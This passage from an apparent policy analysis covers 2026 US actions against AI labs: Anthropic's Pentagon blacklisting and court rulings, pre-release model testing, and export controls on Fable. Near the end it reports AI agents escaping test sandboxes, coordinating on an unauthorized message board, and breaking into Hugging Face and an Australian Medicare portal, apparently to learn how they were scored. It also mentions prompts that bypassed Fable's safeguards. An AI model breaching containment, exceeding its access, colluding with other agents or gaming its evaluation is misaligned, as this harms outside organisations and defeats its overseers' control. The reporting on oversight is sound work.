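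The argument about who should decide doesn't depend on those incidents, and it is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy its AI elsewhere. It is a much weaker reason for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates mortgage companies, to stop using Claude, as the agency did after Trump's post.

### Two threats that contradict each other

At a single meeting, Hegseth threatened Anthropic with both the Defense Production Act, which is for products the country can't do without, and a supply-chain-risk designation, which is for products too dangerous to keep. Lin treated the combination as evidence that Hegseth didn't really fear sabotage.

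The two threats can be reconciled if Claude was a hazard because it was indispensable. The more an army depends on a supplier, the more damage that supplier can do, and by Michael's own account the Pentagon had been relying on a single model.

That explains why officials were worried, but not the remedies they threatened. If they believed that Anthropic might secretly corrupt its models, forcing the company to keep supplying them would have been reckless. Trump's post was similarly inconsistent, condemning Anthropic as a danger to American troops and then demanding six more months of its help. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because each one gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing.

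Hegseth never invoked the DPA against Anthropic, so no court has decided what he could have done with it. A priority order under Title I might have ended the dispute, depending on what he asked for.

The easier demand would have been for the existing Claude Gov without the two limits. Anthropic wouldn't have had to change any software, because the limits existed only in the contract. But the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders let a company reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that the policy wasn't regularly established, because the company had already rewritten it for the Pentagon and dropped most of it in negotiations.

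The government would have had a harder time making Anthropic retrain Claude to do things it had learned to refuse. Under the same rules, a company can reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a Claude trained for autonomous weapons is arguably a new product. Anthropic would probably also have claimed that forced retraining violated its freedom of speech, a question the courts haven't settled.

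Hegseth had just told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from, which would have weakened either demand. Title I's strict scarcity test applies when the government controls the general distribution of a product in the civilian market, but to put a defense order ahead of other work, the government needs only to consider the order's priority necessary or appropriate for national defense. Hegseth's remark would have made it awkward to call an order necessary, though a court might well have deferred to him. The DPA might have kept Claude available to the military for a while, but it looks like a poor tool for rewriting a model or its terms of use.

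### The laws behind the designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026). The older law, Section 3252, dates from 2010 and applies to the military's national security systems. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered.

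The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Its definition is broader, because it covers the risk that "any person," and not only an adversary, may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to Lawfare, officials can use the 2018 act to exclude a supplier from potentially all federal contracts. When Hegseth acted, there was only one publicly reported use of either law, from September 2025. (Congress had kept Huawei out of federal purchasing through other legislation.)

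The designation barred less than Hegseth announced. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that under Section 3252 a contractor could still use Claude for its commercial customers and other federal agencies. They said it could also use Claude to write software for a military system, as long as Anthropic wasn't a formal subcontractor on the project. The law firm Wiley lists these concessions in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawyers also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic.

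That ban was potentially the most dangerous part of the affair for Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply much of the computing that Anthropic uses to train and run its models, and both sell to the Pentagon. Under a literal reading of Hegseth's post, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. A defense secretary with that power could shut down almost any frontier lab without giving it any orders about its models. Such power would have been very close to state command, but the government did not try to defend the ban in court.

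### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's contractor ban and the Section 3252 designation. The three measures had been in full effect for less than four weeks.

Lin's August ruling made that victory more permanent. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Michael had justified the designation partly by the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press," and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. Lin also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before acting.

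Lin ruled that Section 3252 is about covert acts such as hacking, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. In her view, negotiating stubbornly does not make a company an adversary. She also found procedural failures. Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss less intrusive measures. The Pentagon's own rules required the undersecretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

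The government's explanation also changed during the case. On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk that a future version would arrive with hidden changes. Lin concluded that officials had decided on the punishment first and looked for reasons later.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had barely argued it. She also made clear that the Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time through ordinary purchasing decisions.

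### The appeals court's answer

Under the 2018 act, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges did not want to manage how the military obtained AI during the fighting. They weighed that concern against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to their order as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

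On September 25 the panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined him. Their main reasons are summarized by Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*:

- The Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation.
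- Hegseth had not punished Anthropic for its opinions. He acted because it refused a contract term he considered essential, and not because it favored more regulation of AI.
- Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.
- The president and the defense secretary, rather than judges, must weigh the risks of a new military technology against each other.

One weakness in the opinion is that every frontier model is unpredictable, including the ones the Pentagon bought instead. At the hearing in May, Katsas said that even without the "crazy rhetoric" and the worry about a kill switch, the Pentagon had a legitimate concern because "the model is unpredictable." But according to Lin, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than other models of its kind. Anthropic's insistence on two contract terms, and the distrust that followed, set it apart. If that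 is enough, the government could designate almost any supplier that bargains hard over how the military may use its product.

In its defense, the majority was reviewing a decision about the Pentagon's own systems, where courts usually give the executive branch the most latitude. Judges have no good way to estimate how likely a model is to fail in combat. A defense secretary who waited for proof of sabotage might also get it too late to act.

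Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply-chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet. She had made her doubts clear at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind.

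The courts split partly because they applied different statutes, and Anthropic fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary." But the judges also disagreed about motive. Lin read Hegseth's attack on "sanctimonious rhetoric" as direct evidence of retaliation, while the majority in Washington saw a contract dispute.

### What stands now

| Measure | Effect | Position in late November 2026 |
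|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Told all federal agencies to stop using Claude | Lin ruled against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's contractor ban | Told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it illegal, and the government concedes that no statute supports it |
| Section 3252 designation | Excluded Anthropic from the military's national security systems | Lin ruled it illegal |
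| 2018 act designation | Excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | In force |

Lin ruled that Anthropic should get a permanent injunction and an order canceling the Section 3252 designation, and she refused to delay the injunction by a week. The ruling helps Anthropic very little inside the Pentagon while the other designation stands. It mostly helps outside the Pentagon, because civilian agencies can buy Claude again and contractors can deal with Anthropic on non-military work.

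On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider (Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026)). In the petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Anthropic received less procedural protection than suspected foreign terrorist organizations do. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, supports the request, as do other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The trade group CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, called the ruling troubling and warned that it leaves contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk (CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s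 Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026)).

By November 20, the full D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. That record is weak evidence, since full-court rehearings are rare and the court denies most requests for them.

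The government has its own appeal in California against the March injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It isn't clear whether the government has also appealed the August decision. There was no sign of a settlement by late November.

### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon took longer than planned to remove Claude. On March 5 its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to do so, until September 1. On September 10 Michael told Vincent and other reporters that the removal was about 90 percent complete. Officials do not appear to have confirmed publicly that they met his new target of the end of September.

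Even so, the military replaced most of its use of the only frontier model on its classified networks in a little over six months. The work was expensive and inconvenient because the military had to test and approve new models and contractors had to rebuild products around them. By comparison, replacing the model would have taken three years in the hypothetical case of fusion between the Army and Northlight.

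Other officials were less eager to give up Anthropic's products. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and briefed several agencies on it. News reports in the California court record indicate that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying Mythos that month. The White House held talks with Amodei about working together on Mythos.

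The disagreement became public in September. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that Anthropic was "back on the right side" and that "we trust Anthropic." A day later Michael wrote on X that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. Each correctly described his own department's position. On September 25, the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's reasons for distrusting Anthropic. Four days later, Amodei signed the White House accord on AI standards.

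### The effect on Anthropic's business

Anthropic told the California court that full enforcement of Trump's and Hegseth's measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100 percent, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars." Within weeks, more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

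These were partly forecasts, and the worst case did not happen because Lin's injunction blocked most of the measures in March. By September, Anthropic was saying that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business and hurt its reputation ahead of a planned public offering, Reuters reported. This is Anthropic's own estimate, and the company has an interest in a high figure while it is suing.

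The designation doesn't seem to have worried investors for long. Government lawyers pointed out to Judge Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen since then. She answered that the rise reflected her injunction and didn't show what would happen without it. The increase shows that investors did not expect the blacklisting to ruin the company, but by then her injunction had blocked the part that could have. The dispute also brought Anthropic some customers, including users who pushed the Claude app to the top of the App Store.

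It is hard to say how much the designation alone cost Anthropic, because the company was growing quickly for other reasons and no public figures separate lost military sales from other changes in its revenue.

### Command over labs, or over purchases?

Hegseth's designation was binding, and a federal appeals court has upheld it, but it applies only to the Pentagon and its suppliers. It did not change the company's behavior. Anthropic kept both of the limits that Hegseth had demanded it drop, announced Mythos five weeks after the designation, and released Fable, a constrained version of Mythos, in June.

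He may have had more success with other companies. Google signed its classified agreement in late April, after seeing what happened to Anthropic, and accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. This is some evidence that the power works as a threat. However, Google could have wanted the business anyway, and xAI had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms before the blacklisting.

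Another event in 2026 looks more like state command. Three days after Anthropic released Fable, the government used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals from the model. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign, so it shut off access for everyone, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026). The order affected a product on public sale, and Anthropic obeyed it at once. In the Pentagon dispute, it had resisted for months and was still selling Claude to nearly everyone else.

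The blacklisting shows that the state firmly controls what the military buys and is willing to punish a supplier that resists, but not that it controls what a lab builds or sells to the public. The only measure that might have given it that control was the ban on all business with Anthropic, which did not survive in court.

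## Government testing of models before release

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable off the market, ten days after Trump confirmed in an executive order that government testing of new models was voluntary. The two actions conflict less than they seem to, because the order left the government's older powers over AI companies intact.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

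In August 2024 the AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It could study what a model could do and suggest improvements, but it could not block a release. Biden's memorandum that October made the institute the industry's main contact for this testing. The institute carried out the first published tests jointly with its British counterpart.

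Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. He directed the staff to focus on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the voluntary agreements stayed in place.

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to give CAISI access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic were already taking part, so the program now covered every main frontier lab except Meta, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026).

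### Why Mythos changed the government's position

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic disclosed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, but declined to release it publicly (InfoQ, *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to a small group of partners so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar.

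This created two problems for the government. A hostile state or criminal group with such a model could break into power grids, banks and federal networks. Defenders also needed the model early enough to fix the flaws before attackers could use them, but Anthropic, a private company, was deciding which defenders got it, and a hospital or federal agency outside its group could not force it to give them access.

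Until then, the administration had mostly treated government oversight of new models as an obstacle to American leadership. By mid-May, Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the administration turning toward testing, "albeit inconsistently and ambiguously" (*Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, 2026). They presumed officials had begun to take the cyber risks seriously, and suggested officials might also have realized the military and businesses would be slow to adopt models they didn't trust.

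The evidence for the cyber explanation is strong. The executive order that followed applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities, whereas Biden's testing program also covered biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Officials intervened in an OpenAI release in June because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios.

### How the order changed before Trump signed it

The White House planned a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on May 21 and canceled it hours before. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* attributes the change to reported calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Trump signed a revised order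 on June 2 without a ceremony.

Earlier drafts would have asked companies for up to 90 days of access before release, and the final version asks for up to 30. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the shorter period attracted attention because of press reports about the drafts. For a lab that replaces its models every few months, 90 days would be a large part of a model's time at the frontier. A competitor that stayed out of the program could use that time to catch up.

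The scrapped draft, like the final order, presented the government's prescreening as voluntary, according to The Washington Times (2026), so industry did not turn a mandatory scheme into a voluntary one. Trump added an explicit statement that the order does not authorize licensing. That mattered because officials had disagreed for weeks about how restrictive and mandatory the program should be, and without the statement, a voluntary scheme could have become the first stage of a compulsory one.

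The labs were involved in the policy from early on. Anthropic wrote at the end of June that it had worked with the government for ten weeks while officials developed the order's approach, which means the work began about two weeks after the company disclosed Mythos.

### What the order lets agencies do

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the main work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. They had 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models cross the threshold and become "covered frontier models," after consulting CISA's director and White House officials.

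The order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through CAISI's parent agency, and doesn't mention CAISI.

The three agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
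- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. If Northlight, the hypothetical lab, planned to give a covered model to banks and power companies on October 1, officials could have it from September 1. Ordinary customers might not get it until November. Federal defenders therefore get a head start on everyone else, including the companies that run critical infrastructure.

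During that time, agencies can measure the model's hacking abilities and share the results with the developer "as appropriate." The framework has to protect the company's trade secrets and restrict how officials use the model, but the order leaves those restrictions to be worked out later. They matter because the NSA breaks into foreign computers as part of its job, and a lab that lends it a powerful hacking model for a month would want to know whether the agency may use the model in its own operations.

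The order sets no penalty for a company that declines, such as a fine, a delay or the loss of federal contracts, and it gives no official the power to reject a model.

Under Section 3(c), nothing in "this section" should be interpreted as authorizing a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so an agency can't rely on the order to create one. But Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. The text is therefore narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described to Axios.

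### The order to withdraw Fable

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9. It released Mythos 5 only to Glasswing partners and put Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, on public sale. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat those safeguards, with help from the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers. Anthropic had therefore already cooperated in the kind of testing the June 2 order called for.

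Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found prompts that got past some of the safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. In response, the company disabled both models for everyone.

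Sacks and Anthropic disagree about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the bypass as making a cyberweapon usable. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, that the company had refused, and that export controls were a last resort. In its statement that day, Anthropic did not mention an earlier request. It called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor, and argued that applying the same standard to every lab would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

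The published technical evidence favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. It also says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the dispute and found both extraordinarily strong. Officials had some reason for caution, since they had one demonstration and couldn't know on June 12 whether a worse bypass would follow. That would justify an urgent investigation more easily than a worldwide withdrawal.

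#### The export-control argument

The legal basis was also uncertain. The department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that it needs a license, effective immediately. Just Security notes that officials have used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China. Rozenshtein describes this case as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

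An export normally involves sending something abroad, but under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Fable is difficult to fit under these rules because its users never receive the technology. They send prompts and get answers, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

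The deemed-export rule exempts compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it. Officials could still argue that a chatbot's answers are exports because of distillation, in which a foreign lab asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers to copy much of the first one's ability. But it is hard to see why that possibility should make an answer an export when the possibility of recovering code doesn't make compiled software one.

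The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country. Rozenshtein still considers the legal theory plausible, and sounder than the Pentagon's supply-chain case, because some of a model's answers might be controlled technology. But he points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted existing law covered it.

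The courts had little time to settle the question, because the controls ended a week after a company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Anthropic itself had complied with the controls within hours. A company that breaks export rules can face criminal charges.

#### What Anthropic did to get the models back

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to the public on July 1. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. The department reserved the right to require licenses again if the company broke those promises or circumstances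 changed.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier makes Fable refuse more harmless requests during ordinary coding. This is the clearest known case of government pressure changing how a frontier model behaves for the public, although the change was to the safeguards around the model and not the model itself.

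Anthropic committed to giving officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It also promised to assign staff to work with the officials, set aside computing power for government testing, and show them its reports on attackers before publication.

It is unclear how much of this was a concession. Some of the promises extended work that was already nearly two years old, and Dario Amodei had called in June for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. But he wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process with protection against political favoritism, and Lutnick's secret letter had none of those features.

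### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

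Lutnick also spoke to Altman on June 24. He wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model, in the words of Axios' source. Altman wrote in a memo to employees that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis," The Decoder reported.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners on June 26. It had expected it might have to stagger the launch but had not anticipated such severe limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Publicly, OpenAI described the arrangement in milder terms, writing that it had told the government about the partners' participation. Fortune (2026) reported that the company considered its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, but did not want the process to become the "long-term default."

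CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who objected to that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

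Lutnick had used different language a week earlier, writing on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5," as quoted by GovCon Wire. The export controls legally required his approval for Fable. No law required approval for GPT-5.6, but OpenAI still waited until officials were satisfied.

### The framework that stayed secret

In mid-July the White House launched a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, as the June order required. The same week, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun deciding which companies and agencies could have the newest models. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made those choices through their own cybersecurity programs. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

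The order calls for the government and the lab to choose trusted partners together. If CNBC's two sources were right, the government already had more say than the lab in that choice before the framework was finished. Early access is valuable because a bank that can use a new model to search its systems for security flaws weeks before its rivals is safer during those weeks. Officials who control the list of partners can therefore reward or disappoint many companies besides the labs.

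The administration finished the framework by August 3, two days after the deadline, and invited companies to the White House the next day to discuss it. An official confirmed this but would not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc." The framework was still unpublished on September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

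The order made the benchmarking process classified, which is easy to defend because a published list of tasks would help attackers see which abilities worry the NSA. That doesn't explain why the public can't read the other testing rules, such as how long agencies keep a model, what they may do with it and how a company can dispute a finding.

Officials have confirmed only that the framework is voluntary and covers the evaluation of new models. Its other terms presumably follow the order's outline, with up to 30 days of access and jointly chosen partners. Without the framework's text, outsiders can't check whether officials treat all labs alike, and a lab can't easily show that a demand it receives is unusual.

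In late September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British government testers until it had taken steps to secure American systems, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). It isn't clear whether the companies agreed. The request fits the order's idea that federal agencies should see a model before "other trusted partners" do, but it could make testing worse. Britain's institute had helped test Fable before its launch, and if it gets a model late, the developer loses an experienced team when flaws are easiest to fix.

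### Is the testing voluntary?

Several facts support the administration's account. No law requires a lab to submit a model to the NSA or CAISI. OpenAI had already been showing GPT-5.6 to officials, and Anthropic had withheld Mythos in April without a government order, so limiting launches was already an industry practice when the government requested it. Technology leaders also seem to have persuaded Trump to soften the order, which one would not expect if the government simply gave the industry instructions. Labs can also benefit from testing, because officials may find a flaw before criminals do.

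The opposing argument is that a request means something different when it comes from an official who can punish a refusal. Lutnick's controls on Anthropic were still in force when he spoke to Altman on June 24, so OpenAI's executives could see what had happened to a competitor whose model worried the Commerce Department. OpenAI also sells to the Pentagon, and a government that could blacklist Anthropic over a contract clause might find ways to hurt another supplier.

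| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government action | Binding license requirement | Request |
| Timing | Three days after public release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody | About 20 approved partners |
| Time until general access | 19 days | 13 days from the limited launch |
| What came before access | New safeguards and promises to the Commerce Department | More CAISI tests and meetings with officials |

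A request kept the public from using a new model for about as long as an order did, which is the main reason to doubt that "voluntary" describes what happened in June. The doubt is stronger if Sacks's account is accurate, because it means officials asked Anthropic to act and issued a legal order when it refused.

The government was probably concerned about hacking, not only continuing its feud with Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein cited reports that officials had no plans to apply them to similar models. But within two weeks officials had also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to restrict its model, although they used different tools for the two companies.

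OpenAI changed its plans and accepted limits it had neither expected nor wanted. Nobody outside the company can establish how much it was motivated by fear of an export order and how much by a judgment that waiting two weeks would earn goodwill. OpenAI said a short delay was the best path to a broad release, which is consistent with either motive.

A lab that refused a government request would risk a lot to gain little. Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its best public model, while OpenAI, which cooperated, lost about two. A refusal would also be risky for the government, because a long ban on a leading model could weaken confidence in the American AI industry and push customers toward Chinese models. That risk gives officials a reason to settle quickly, as they did with both companies, but not a reason to stop making requests.

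The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives officials more orderly ways to get some of what they want. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the president could use it to survey the labs every quarter about their most capable models, including those they use only internally, and to sponsor voluntary agreements in which the labs jointly hold back models with certain abilities, with some protection from antitrust lawsuits. Neither step would give officials a general power to block releases, which would require an act of Congress. Until Congress passes one, a lab with a powerful hacking model has to guess which government requests it can safely refuse.

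Government testing of models of this kind suggests that the state is gaining control over when labs release them and to whom. The government has exercised this control mostly through requests, and so far for only a few weeks at a time. The labs still decide what to train.

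## The 2026 security incidents and the White House accord

People who expect the government to take control of AI often think an accident will trigger it. There is precedent in other industries. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

In the summer of 2026, several AI labs disclosed that their models had entered other organizations' computers without permission. No one seems to have died, so these accidents are only a partial test of the prediction.

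### Agents that left their test environments

To measure how well AI agents can hack, labs give them targets inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep them away from real systems. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

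Other developers had similar problems. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered outside systems, and Meta disclosed its own incident (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also announced a serious containment failure (LawAI, 2026), so public ownership does not necessarily prevent this kind of accident.

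The victims included the Australian government. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and the government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

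Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June. CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 around that time, and it isn't clear whether its staff knew about any of the cases.

The White House met the labs on August 4 to discuss its secret testing framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) connects the meeting to the incidents, but Trump ordered the framework in June, before the Hugging Face breach. The framework also covers models nearing release, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test.

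### What the six companies signed

The White House's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). All five main frontier labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the accord, as did the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta had stayed out of the Genesis Mission and the testing agreements with CAISI.

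The text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely." It then sets out four layers of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces in detail:

1. **Internal monitoring.** The company tracks its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
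2. **An internal check.** A separate team confirms that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensure that the company acts on them.

Suppose an agent at Northlight, the hypothetical lab, gets onto the internet during a test. The monitoring software should raise an alarm. If an engineer has switched the alarm off to save time, the internal team should notice. If that team answers to an executive who is in a hurry to launch, the auditor should still find the gap and tell the board committee. The committee should then make management close it. But if the committee decides the launch can't wait, the accord gives no official the power to stop it, and Northlight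 doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company.

The accord resembles part of the rules for corporate accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, listed companies need internal financial controls and an independent audit committee, and an outside auditor checks their books. Congress also created a body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false reports. The accord has similar requirements for companies, but no equivalent of the inspection body or the criminal penalty.

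### What the accord leaves out

The accord has no penalties, and it originally had no deadlines. It has no federal inspector, and each company chooses its own auditor. It doesn't specify a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold back a release. It also doesn't require companies to report incidents to the government or the public, even though Australia had waited about three months to learn of a breach.

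The signers wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it. Having signed this, the companies will find it harder to argue later that mandatory audits are unworkable, but they could still argue that a law is unnecessary because they already do what it would require.

Existing law might make some of the promises enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and has done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. A lab that advertised an independent audit and never had one done could face a similar case. However, the administration's Action Plan called for a review of FTC actions that burden AI developers, so such a lawsuit seems unlikely for now.

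### The argument over self-policing

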